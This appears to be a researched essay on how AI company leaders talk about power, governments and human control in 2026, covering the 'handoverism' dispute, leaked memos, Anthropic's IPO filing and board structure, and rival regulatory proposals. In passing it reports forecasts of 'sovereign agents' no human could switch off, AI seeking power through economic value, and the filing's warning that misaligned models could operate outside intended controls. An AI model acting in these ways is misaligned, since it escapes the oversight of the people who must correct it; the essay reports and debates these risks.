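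In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) argues, much as Davidson and colleagues and Carvalho warn, that rulers who no longer need soldiers, officials or workers have little reason to bargain with the people they rule. Unlike those writers, Ball works for a company that is building AI. Ball adds that the state's revenue could come from data centres instead of taxes on human work, and that people could lose their influence even while elections continue. In this account, the state may become stronger than ever while its citizens lose power to it.

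Ball also wrote that no company or oligopoly should control the economy or the basic structure of society. But he doesn't recommend spreading AI as widely as possible, because a world where any malicious individual could easily harm millions would also be out of balance. He prefers to set powerful interests against one another, as the American founders tried to do. This middle position suits OpenAI, which sells access to closed models on a huge scale.

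Ball held part of this view before he joined OpenAI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that produces a podcast, he said that the nation-state depends on a balance between capital and labour that AI could upset. He also said that "the most successful conquerors of the modern era are business enterprises, not countries", to explain why an AI that wanted power would probably make itself economically valuable instead of starting a war. Out of context, the line could be mistaken for a prediction that companies will become more powerful than states.

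Ball's best-known argument is in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which he adapted from an October lecture at Harvard and which OpenAI put on its website on 18 November. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reported the lecture's reasoning. Researchers largely agree that AI will exceed human intelligence. Once it does, AI systems will be better than people at running companies and governments. People in the industry therefore assume that control of institutions will pass to AI, whether or not they like the idea. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," Ball said.

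Ball said he despised this view. His moral objection was that people should keep primacy in human affairs, and he complained that the industry has no positive vision of how institutions would work alongside advanced AI. His empirical objection was that someone who shared the consensus five or ten years ago, if told about today's AI, would probably have predicted far more unemployment and loss of human control than has happened.

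The empirical objection is weaker than the moral one. It shows that the believers in inevitability were wrong about speed, but their main claim is about the eventual outcome, which slow progress doesn't refute. Ball seems to know this, since he told the audience that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". Outsiders could test his argument by watching whether firms managed by AI systems start taking business from firms managed by people.

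In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ball imagined an ideal future government as small as the American one of the eighteenth century, with AI doing the technical administration and people making only the political decisions. Politicians depend on officials for most of what they know, and the few politicians left in such a government would rely on AI for it, though Ball would say that people remain in charge.

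In a memo titled *On the Loose*, he also forecast "sovereign agents", AI systems that would run on many machines at once, so that no human could switch them off or be called their owner. Axios quoted the memo in *Sam Altman's sobering siren* in September 2026.

### The November 2026 dispute over human control

By the time OpenAI published Ball's essay, people in Silicon Valley were calling the view he attacked "handoverism", the belief that humanity will or should hand control of its future to AI. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quoted an unnamed employee of a large AI lab who said that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome" but that he saw no other option after superintelligence. On 16 November, three days before Anthropic's shares began trading, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley brought the term to a wider audience (Parekh, 2026, *‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand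 AI the Keys?*).

On 25 November Mills reported in Axios that many people inside Anthropic held a version of this belief. She wrote that a consensus had developed among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and didn't say how many employees agreed. In the reasoning she described, it makes sense to let a car drive itself once statistics show it is safer than a human driver, and refusing to let AI decide becomes irrational or even unethical once it is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters.

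The argument from self-driving cars to AI government leaves out whether people can change their minds. A passenger chooses the car's destination, and a legislature can ban the cars. But an AI with authority over a society would also have authority over whether to give it back. So a person could consistently support letting AI make thousands of specific decisions but oppose letting it govern.

Mills linked the employees' view to Amodei by citing his public remarks and a years-old company slide about a "god in a box". In November 2024, Amodei said that AI systems might one day lead research groups and order humans around. In an essay that year, he imagined a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. In February 2026, he told The New York Times that people would want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical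 cases", and he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first. Mills also reported him saying that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI.

Rival executives had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, responded to an Anthropic breakthrough in mathematics by writing on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said that month, "I want people to have the agency over the future". At the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

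They had political reasons to say so. Mills reported that some AI leaders were privately worried that talk of handing decisions to AI was feeding public hostility to the technology. That week Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, told Axios that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

Amodei replied on X the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI, that it was "absurd" to suggest he did, and that his essays had constantly called for democratic control of the technology. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the phrase Altman had used. He said he had mixed views on automating particular jobs, because AI that drives cars or designs cancer drugs could save many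 lives, but society might need to slow some uses to protect jobs or to stop AI from building its successors with too little supervision.

He also accused rival companies of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" and of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, agreed with his criticism of the slogans. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman had warned that AI would put nation-states under severe strain. An Axios spokesperson stood by the report, telling Newsweek that the article "speaks for itself".

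Amodei's denial and the Axios report can both be accurate, because Axios reported that some employees favour giving some decisions to AI, while Amodei denied that he personally wants people to give up their free will. The wording about free will came from the headline and from critics. His post could not establish what his employees believe, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his own earlier remarks about it.

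Other people disagree about how to interpret Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public, and thought that the Axios story's claims about "top AI executives" largely reflected a line that OpenAI often promotes. Jan Leike, a senior researcher at Anthropic, has also rejected the view that Ball described. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, responds that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. He cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay, so her estimate is best treated as an informed guess.

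Some people outside Anthropic share this belief. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who finds it easy to oppose a handover in principle but thinks that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI, whatever they intend. Boaz Barak, also of OpenAI, wants people to stay in control by using AI systems to monitor others. His plan requires a limit on the speed of progress, which he doesn't know how to set.

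Mowshowitz thinks no company has a workable alternative to a handover, short of not building superintelligence. If he is right, the executives were disagreeing only about wording while their companies moved in the same direction. Some evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which said that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September 2026 and was speeding up work on the next model. Amodei says this kind of development may need limits.

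### Changes with audience and year

Altman said different things about AI to different audiences around a single week in September 2026, just before OpenAI released its Astra model, and he was probably telling at least some of them what they wanted to hear. He told important customers that Astra would be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters". He told Axios that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". He told technology ministers from the G20 that OpenAI did not want to be the only company or to "suck up all value", and that "people should run the future, not AI". That month he also told the UN Security Council that autonomous systems could make decisions that people no longer understood or controlled.

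These statements don't contradict one another, but Altman emphasized invention when speaking to buyers and modesty when speaking to governments. His tone has changed more over the years than between audiences. In 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and by 2026 he described OpenAI as "pragmatic centrists" who avoided both blind optimism and doom.

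Zuckerberg and Musk have been more consistent. Zuckerberg made the same argument for broad access on a podcast in January 2025 and in a policy essay eighteen months later, although it served Meta's interest in open-weight models both times. Musk made his prediction about pets when he was a critic of AI companies and has stood by it since becoming the owner of one, so he probably did not invent it to sell xAI's products.

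Ball's views changed more. Before joining OpenAI, he thought a model was quite unlikely to go rogue and that the military's real problem was adopting AI too slowly. By August 2026, he was writing that states might soon be able to use force without cooperative soldiers, and that risks from AI systems acting on their own "should by now be clear and present". His new employer is one possible reason for the change. Another is the Hugging Face break-in, which happened between the two statements and would have given anyone good reason to reconsider.

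Amodei speculated more freely about AI giving orders in a long podcast in 2024, before the Axios story, than he did after it, in the week following his company's stock-market debut. But he had called for democratic control of AI months before the company went public or journalists had heard of handoverism, so the dispute didn't create that position.

Even consistent public statements are weak evidence of intentions. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out in Pillay's round-up that companies often sound idealistic in public while "hard-nosed business logic" drives their decisions. By late 2026 executives would say they wanted people to stay in control whether or not they did, because voters would punish any other answer. Admissions against the speaker's interest, such as Hassabis's remark about too much responsibility and Amodei's inclusion of AI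 companies among the threats, are somewhat better evidence. But they can also help a company's reputation, and neither man gave anything up by making them.

Leaders' promises are more useful when they are specific enough to be broken. Altman pledged that OpenAI would refuse an order for mass surveillance even if it became legal, and the public could one day check whether he kept that promise. "People should run the future" is too vague to check, since a company could automate nearly all its work and still claim that a person was in charge.

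## Private documents, leaked memos and stock-market filings

Company leaders have been blunter about power in private messages than in interviews. Lawsuits and leaks have made some of these messages public, but people selected most of them for release, often to win a lawsuit or embarrass the writer. Anthropic also had to describe its risks and governance before it could sell shares.

### The 2017 argument over control of OpenAI

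Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and sued it in 2024 over its change from a nonprofit into a commercial company. The case made years of the founders' emails public. The most revealing are from 2017, when the founders realised that building AGI would take more money than they could raise as a charity. That July Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, thought AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware, according to a timeline OpenAI published during the lawsuit. (Anthropic's compute commitments alone are now about eighty times that.) The founders planned a for-profit company and had to decide who would run it.

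According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive, and he withheld funding during the negotiations. On 20 September Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, sent an email challenging both Musk and Altman. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes them telling Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI. They replied that he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while saying he hated the job.

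In the email, which Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces, Sutskever and Brockman also explained why they didn't trust the threat of resignations to restrain a bad boss. Musk had argued that his colleagues' greatest power was their ability to leave. They replied that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual, so a resignation would change little. They said OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and should not create one by accident.

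Musk had a similar fear about a rival. In 2016 he wrote that a victory for DeepMind would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*. The article also attributes to Musk the statement that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, but Sutskever and Brockman wrote those words. They were repeating Musk's worry back to him, and they added that they shared it.

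These emails are the best evidence so far that some founders really believed a company could outmatch states. Sutskever and Brockman were bargaining over their own positions, so they had reason to exaggerate Musk's ambition. But their warning about a dictatorship could only persuade people who already thought that whoever controlled AGI might rule. None of them seems to have asked what the US government would be doing in the meantime. Altman did mention regulation when he proposed the project to Musk in May 2015, writing that they would obviously comply with all of it and "aggressively support" it.

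The emails are much less useful for distinguishing fear from ambition, because someone who fears another person controlling AGI and someone who wants to control it himself share the same belief about what AGI can do. Musk may have had both motives. After the others rejected his terms, he suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, and then left. The founders were also thinking about money. In a private diary from 2017, which the court unsealed in January 2026, Brockman asked himself what would take him "to $1B".

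OpenAI released its timeline as a defendant and picked messages that made Musk look power-hungry. The September email is harder to dismiss as selective because it embarrasses both sides. Sutskever and Brockman also told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes their question to him about AGI, "How does it connect to your political goals?" Altman was openly interested in politics at the time and had published a platform for California candidates that July.

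### Kevin Roose on the founders' motives

Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist, wrote about the motives of Amodei, Altman and Hassabis in *The AGI Chronicles*, published in October 2026. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarizes Roose's view of the three men, drawing on the book, interviews and podcasts. In this account, Altman works out what people want and gives it to them, or appears to, and many former colleagues complain that he tells different people different things. VandeHei concludes that Altman wants the biggest and fastest version of everything, "but the purpose is the mystery".

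Amodei used to give every new Anthropic employee a copy of Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, and he has compared himself to the physicist Leo Szilard. Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction, urged colleagues to keep it secret, drafted the letter that persuaded Roosevelt to start an atomic programme, and later tried to restrain the bomb's use. VandeHei thinks Amodei believes he is building the bomb and has to finish it before someone reckless does, though it is unclear whether that someone is China or Altman.

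The comparison also concerns the state, since the army took over Szilard's project and ignored him when he objected to dropping the bomb on Japanese cities. Anyone who gives that book to all his new staff has surely thought about governments taking over a decisive technology, even if he says little about it in interviews.

Hassabis had expected a laboratory directed by scientists and world leaders to build AI and show its work to the public only after solving the big problems. He then sold DeepMind to Google and ended up in a commercial race. His calls for international oversight are somewhat more credible because they match what he reportedly wanted before there was much public pressure to support oversight.

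One weakness of Roose's account is that many of the people who know these men best have quarrelled with them, and some now work for competitors. VandeHei's sketches also reduce a whole book to three character types, so they are better evidence of how insiders see the leaders than of what the leaders want.

### The "god in a box" slide

Litigation has also exposed an old Anthropic slide on product vision. Mills reported that it described the company's "vision for a better world" as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". She dated the slide only to several years ago and did not name its author or anyone who had approved it.

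The phrase is ambiguous. To people who work on AI safety, an AI "in a box" is one that its makers have confined so that it can act on the world only through them. The slide describes company supremacy if the god obeys the owners of the box, but if the god rules, AI systems hold the power. The author may also have been joking, as people do on internal slides.

Anthropic's spokesperson answered Mills in general terms that didn't explain the slide, saying that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. But this is a single slide by an unknown author, and an opponent's lawyers had every reason to pick it out of thousands of documents, so it is close to worthless as evidence of what Anthropic's leaders intend. It would become important if a founder turned out to have written it and presented it to the board.

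### Leaked messages to staff

The authorship of Amodei's leaked memos isn't in doubt. In July 2025 WIRED published one in which he told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators, and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He argued that Anthropic needed the money to stay at the frontier.

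He distinguished between taking Gulf money and building large data centres in the Gulf. He opposed the data centres because he thought AI was likely to be the most powerful technology in the world, and authoritarian governments that held part of its supply chain could use it to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. He also worried that investors who might put in more money later would gain some soft power over the company, so he wanted to see how much it could raise without conceding anything. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's next funding round that September.

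This memo supports the view that Amodei means what he says about AI adding decisively to state power, because he made the same argument to staff as in his essays, even while making an embarrassing admission. It also shows that he worries more about falling behind than about letting an autocrat share the profits. The memo gives little sign that he thinks his company is about to outgrow governments, since he was asking some of them for money and planning how to resist their influence.

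The technology publication The Information reported the second memo on 4 March 2026, after OpenAI agreed to a Pentagon contract on terms that Anthropic had found unacceptable. In the memo, Amodei told staff that OpenAI's safeguards were mostly "safety theater" and that the Trump administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise". Amodei publicly apologised for the memo's tone on 5 March. He said that he had written it within hours of the government's moves against Anthropic, that it didn't reflect his considered views, and that it was out of date.

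The apology makes it harder to tell what he believes about OpenAI, but it suggests that he thought the government could harm him, since he would otherwise have had less reason to apologise. That October, Anthropic repeated a milder form of the complaint about political favour in a document that its lawyers had checked line by line.

In the same week, CNBC obtained a leaked partial transcript of a company meeting at which Altman told employees that they might approve of a strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." Techdirt criticised him for leaving every operational decision to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Altman's comments to staff were blunter than his public remarks about deferring to the government, and they hurt his standing with employees who disliked the contract, so his deference on military operations was probably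 not just a way to please the client.

A message to an entire company is only partly private, and both men must have known that theirs could reach reporters. The leakers and their reasons are unknown. Unfinished documents are even riskier to use as evidence. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that a draft AI bill leaked from Anthropic in October 2026 would have overridden a lot of state law. But a draft may include an option that the company would have dropped.

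### What Anthropic told investors about governments

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a material falsehood or omission in such a document without proving intent to deceive. Lawyers therefore list every risk they can think of, so a warning is usually weak evidence of what managers expect.

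Even so, Anthropic's list of risks is long, at 69,800 words compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Part of the difference may be due to a fashion for longer lists, because Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, used 50,400 words. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports about 94 pages of risks in a filing of about 300.

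In some of these pages, Anthropic warned that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries" and destabilise the geopolitical order. It didn't say who would end up with the power. It added that authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states, and said it would work with free societies to prevent this. These passages add little evidence of the company's beliefs beyond Amodei's essays, which make the same points at greater length.

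Anthropic's warnings about its own government are more specific. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company never named Trump. It raised the risk of being "disproportionately or selectively targeted" and had no plans to change its behaviour, according to an Axios report excerpted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026).

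Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out that companies, especially government contractors, routinely warn about changes in policy. Those warnings are usually about new rules that might hurt the business, whereas Anthropic warned that officials might single it out for its opinions. Its dispute with the Pentagon was already in court, so omitting that risk would have invited lawsuits. Anthropic's refusal to change course is more telling, because a company about to sell shares gains nothing with most investors by announcing that it will keep antagonizing the government.

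The filing also bears on whether AI systems themselves could end up with power. Nolan quotes a warning that Claude does a growing share of the company's coding and research, including its safety research, and that misaligned behaviour in that work could lead to "models operating outside of our intended controls". Yet Mowshowitz says that AI that improves AI is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. So the company has told investors that it must hand more of its research to its models, and that it might lose control of them by doing so.

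Nolan and Mowshowitz disagree about the filing's tone. Nolan thinks these may be the wildest risk disclosures any company has made before going public. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. They are judging the filing by different standards. Its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is extraordinary compared with Meta's filing, but mild compared with Amodei's own estimate, which Nolan reports, of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

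Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow the development of frontier AI on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. That would require government action or an agreement among all the leading developers. The filing is stronger evidence than Amodei's speeches about pacing, because in it the company also tells investors what it is unwilling to sacrifice.

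### Who chooses the directors

Anthropic has separated control from ownership almost completely. Neither the Long-Term Benefit Trust's single Class T share nor the founders' special Class F share has any claim on the company's money. Strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. According to the company's own summary, quoted in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026), the trust and the founders can together elect every director.

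The trust's majority has been less solid in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board in early October, before the share sale. The trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats but had left one vacant, so the other three directors could match its three. Those other directors included Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The chief executive has the deciding vote in a tie, so while the seat stayed empty, Amodei could prevail over the trust's directors if the other two directors not chosen by the trust sided with him.

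The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders can't see exactly how anyone could dissolve the trust. The filing describes the trustees Anthropic wants as people without a financial interest who know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) objects that one of the four trustees runs a leading national security think tank, and argues that the security establishment gained a role in Anthropic's governance without having to buy the company. But one trustee in four can't direct the board, and a think tank isn't part of the government. The appointment does suggest that Anthropic wants to be on good terms with people who advise the American state, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to escape that state.

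OpenAI's arrangement gives public officials more say, because the company reached an agreement on its structure with state attorneys general in October 2025. A critic told Fortune (2026) that if the structure depressed the price of OpenAI's shares in a public sale, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify it, which suggests that OpenAI would need to ask them. The list of risks in OpenAI's own filing would make a good comparison with Anthropic's. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said OpenAI would probably have published its filing by the time Anthropic priced its shares, but in October VandeHei was still calling the company "IPO-bound".

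Keith Porcaro noticed that separating control from ownership creates a weakness that the founders may not have intended. The US government can take private property if it pays just compensation. It could control an ordinary company by taking 51% of the shares, which at Anthropic's target valuation of $1.4 trillion would cost about $714 billion. But it could control Anthropic by taking only the Class T and Class F shares, which have no economic value, and paying whatever a court decided that control was worth. Porcaro thinks that might be far below the full valuation.

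He suggests that the filing may have missed this risk, although Nolan had listed "possible nationalization" among the political dangers in it. The manoeuvre would be novel, and courts might be sceptical. A president acting alone would face the precedent of 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing the steel mills without authority from Congress. Engineers could also quit, leaving the government in control of a much less valuable company.

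Porcaro thinks other AI companies with unequal voting rights have the same weakness. Their founders designed these voting structures to keep control away from investors, who have to buy their votes. The structures offer very little protection against a government that can take the votes and argue about the price afterwards. Founders who were seriously preparing for a contest with the state would have had good reason to choose a different structure.

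## Policy proposals and the role they give to government

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each proposed a plan for regulating frontier AI. All three wanted the US government to oversee them, but they disagreed about whether officials should be able to stop a company from releasing a model.

Leaders of frontier AI developers have asked for regulation on and off since 2023. In May of that year, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models, and Google's Sundar Pichai called AI "too important not to regulate", as Fortune (2023) reported. In May 2025, however, Altman told senators that a heavy-handed approval process like Europe's would be "disastrous".

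Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. Amodei had mixed feelings about a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks, and in 2025 the company backed state laws that mainly required developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. On 10 June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such laws were no longer enough. He argued that earlier rules might have missed the real dangers because nobody yet knew what form they would take. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, was so good at finding security flaws that he was now convinced the risks had arrived.

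### Three schemes from the summer of 2026

Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Developers would have to submit models above a certain size for testing on four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei also wants to take some powers away from the state. He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, stop agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk, and give anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's own.

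Altman proposed a US-led international forum in the Financial Times on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), it would set standards, analyse risks and supply AI technology to countries and companies that follow the rules. He modelled it partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. This is one of his more consistent positions, since OpenAI suggested a similar agency in May 2023 and he raised the idea again at a summit in India in February 2026, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

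*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Hassabis published on 14 July, sets out a plan based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded private body that polices American stockbrokers under the oversight of a federal regulator. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported on 17 July that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

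| | Amodei, 10 June | Altman, 1 July | Hassabis, 14 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | FAA | IAEA, aviation rules and financial standards | FINRA |
| Who examines the models | A federal agency or approved private evaluators | Independent experts working with governments | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
| Power over a release | The government can block or reverse it | Indirect: rule-breakers lose access to technology and markets | None at first; later a model must pass before its US release |
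| What companies keep | A right to challenge decisions in court | The release decision, under OpenAI's separate US plan | A say in the early tests, and for now the release decision |
| Who bears the cost | Developers, possibly with public money for evaluators | Countries and companies that stay outside | Mostly the industry |

### A dangerous model a week before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in a week, and testers discover that it gives real help to someone making a biological weapon.

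In Amodei's essay, the government blocks the release. *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published alongside the essay, sets out the details but leaves much more open. The agency might be able to act directly, or it might have to sue, in which case an emergency order would lapse unless a court upheld it. Another suggested safeguard would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the danger until the developer or an outside evaluator reached the same conclusion. The framework also refers to the risk from models "as deployed", so it is unclear whether the agency could act in the week before release.

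Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the three schemes and described Amodei's as a power to block releases "from Day 1". That description fits the essay better than the framework, in which Anthropic suggests that lawmakers could begin with something lighter.

Under Hassabis's plan, the developer might have submitted the model three weeks earlier, since reviews can begin up to 30 days before release. While the scheme is voluntary, the standards body can only ask the developer to wait. The developer would be free to release the model anyway, at considerable risk to its reputation and its standing with federal officials. If a model failed its review after the scheme became compulsory, the developer could not sell it in the United States but could still sell it abroad.

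Altman's forum would probably not act within a week. It would punish rule-breakers by withholding frontier technology, which would seriously threaten a country without its own AI industry but do little to deter the company that built the model. The decision would therefore depend on national law, for which OpenAI had published a separate plan on 2 June.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a mandatory evaluation of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the US Department of Commerce. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

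In a line-by-line commentary for the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) grants that keeping a single government censor away from new products is a legitimate aim. But she finds the plan weakest against catastrophic risks, because neither publishing a warning nor suing the company afterwards prevents a catastrophe. The missed-deadline rule would remove even the pressure of a published warning when testers were busiest. Khan thinks the plan's soundness depends mainly on that rule, since a draft House bill implied a budget of only about $100 million a year for an office that must compete with the labs for staff. She suggests giving CAISI a time-limited extension when it is late.

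Two weeks after OpenAI published this plan, Altman told the G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). Yet OpenAI's plan would leave the lab with the most important responsibility in this example. Altman could correctly reply that the public would have made the rules through Congress, but one of those rules would prevent the government from saying no.

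Officials have already used stronger powers than most of these schemes would give them. In June, export controls on Anthropic's models briefly forced the company to withdraw them, and OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 first to partners the government had approved. A written scheme would therefore limit the government as well as empower it. Anthropic asked for rules that would treat equally capable models identically and require officials to base decisions only on evidence about risk. After the way the Trump administration treated it, the company has commercial reasons to want those protections, whatever it believes about the risk of catastrophe.

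The schemes also differ in how they treat models before release. Anthropic would require developers to report on unusually risky models that they use internally, and OpenAI wants outside assessors to examine such use. Hassabis's compulsory test applies only when a company wants to put a model on the market, so executives who kept their company's best model for themselves, as in one of the coup scenarios described by Davidson and colleagues, would not have to submit it for testing.

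### State laws and preemption

Preemption means that a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal officials. By June 2026 it was offering considerably more, proposing that Congress adopt the common requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier safety, add compulsory federal evaluation, and then preempt state laws on the same risks.

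Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wanted states to pass near-identical laws until Congress acted, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 15 July 2026), he argued that a patchwork of state laws would burden small companies and divert money from safety. He also thought that states lacked the expertise and classified information to make what he saw as national security decisions.

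Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal regime at least matched the strongest measures in the company's own framework. Even then, preemption would cover only the functions that Congress had expressly taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risks, and developers that obeyed federal law could still be sued under state law. If Anthropic adopted the broad preemption in its leaked October draft, it would be retreating from these conditions.

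The timing of federal preemption matters as much as its scope. Khan points out that California's law already has definitions and penalties in force, whereas there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or progress towards AI that improves itself. If Congress preempted the states before CAISI had those methods, developers could spend years under neither system, which would save them money and leave the public to bear any resulting harm. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), a draft bill that two House members released in June 2026 would preempt state laws on model development for three years and require audits twice a year.

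### Chips for China and open-weight models

Anthropic and OpenAI both support stronger export controls on chips. In June 2026 Amodei called for wider and tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He wanted democracies to form a coalition that shares this supply chain among its members and denies it to adversaries. In its blueprint that month, OpenAI also asked for stronger controls and fewer loopholes. In May, however, OpenAI had supported a global AI body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI's two positions are compatible, since governments often negotiate safety rules with countries they are trying to stay ahead of, but China would have less reason to join a body led by the country restricting its access to chips.

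Export controls on chips give the state a great deal of power over trade, and chip companies lose sales because of them. AI developers' requests for these controls are equally consistent with a sincere fear of authoritarian AI and a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors.

The labs are much more divided over open-weight models, which developers cannot withdraw after release. On 24 July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", and Axios lists Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. Huang, whose company sells chips to almost everyone who runs open models, argued that these models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools.

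Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days later Amodei called for compulsory safety testing and tighter controls on distillation (training a model on another model's output), but he did not ask for a blanket ban on open weights. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). OpenAI released two in 2025 but keeps its most powerful models closed, so signing the letter didn't commit it to giving away anything valuable. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, but a year later he was again promoting broad access as a safeguard.

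Hassabis would apply the same tests to open and closed models that reach the frontier, and would give open-source developers seats on the standards body's board. Using the same tests seems sensible before release, but it does little once an open model is out because, as Khan notes, a developer can't report incidents on computers it doesn't control.

### OpenAI's economic proposals

In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper on industrial policy that gave the state a much larger role. It proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings, and it treated access to AI as a basic requirement for taking part in the economy. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* also mentions tax reform, a four-day working week and more support for child care.

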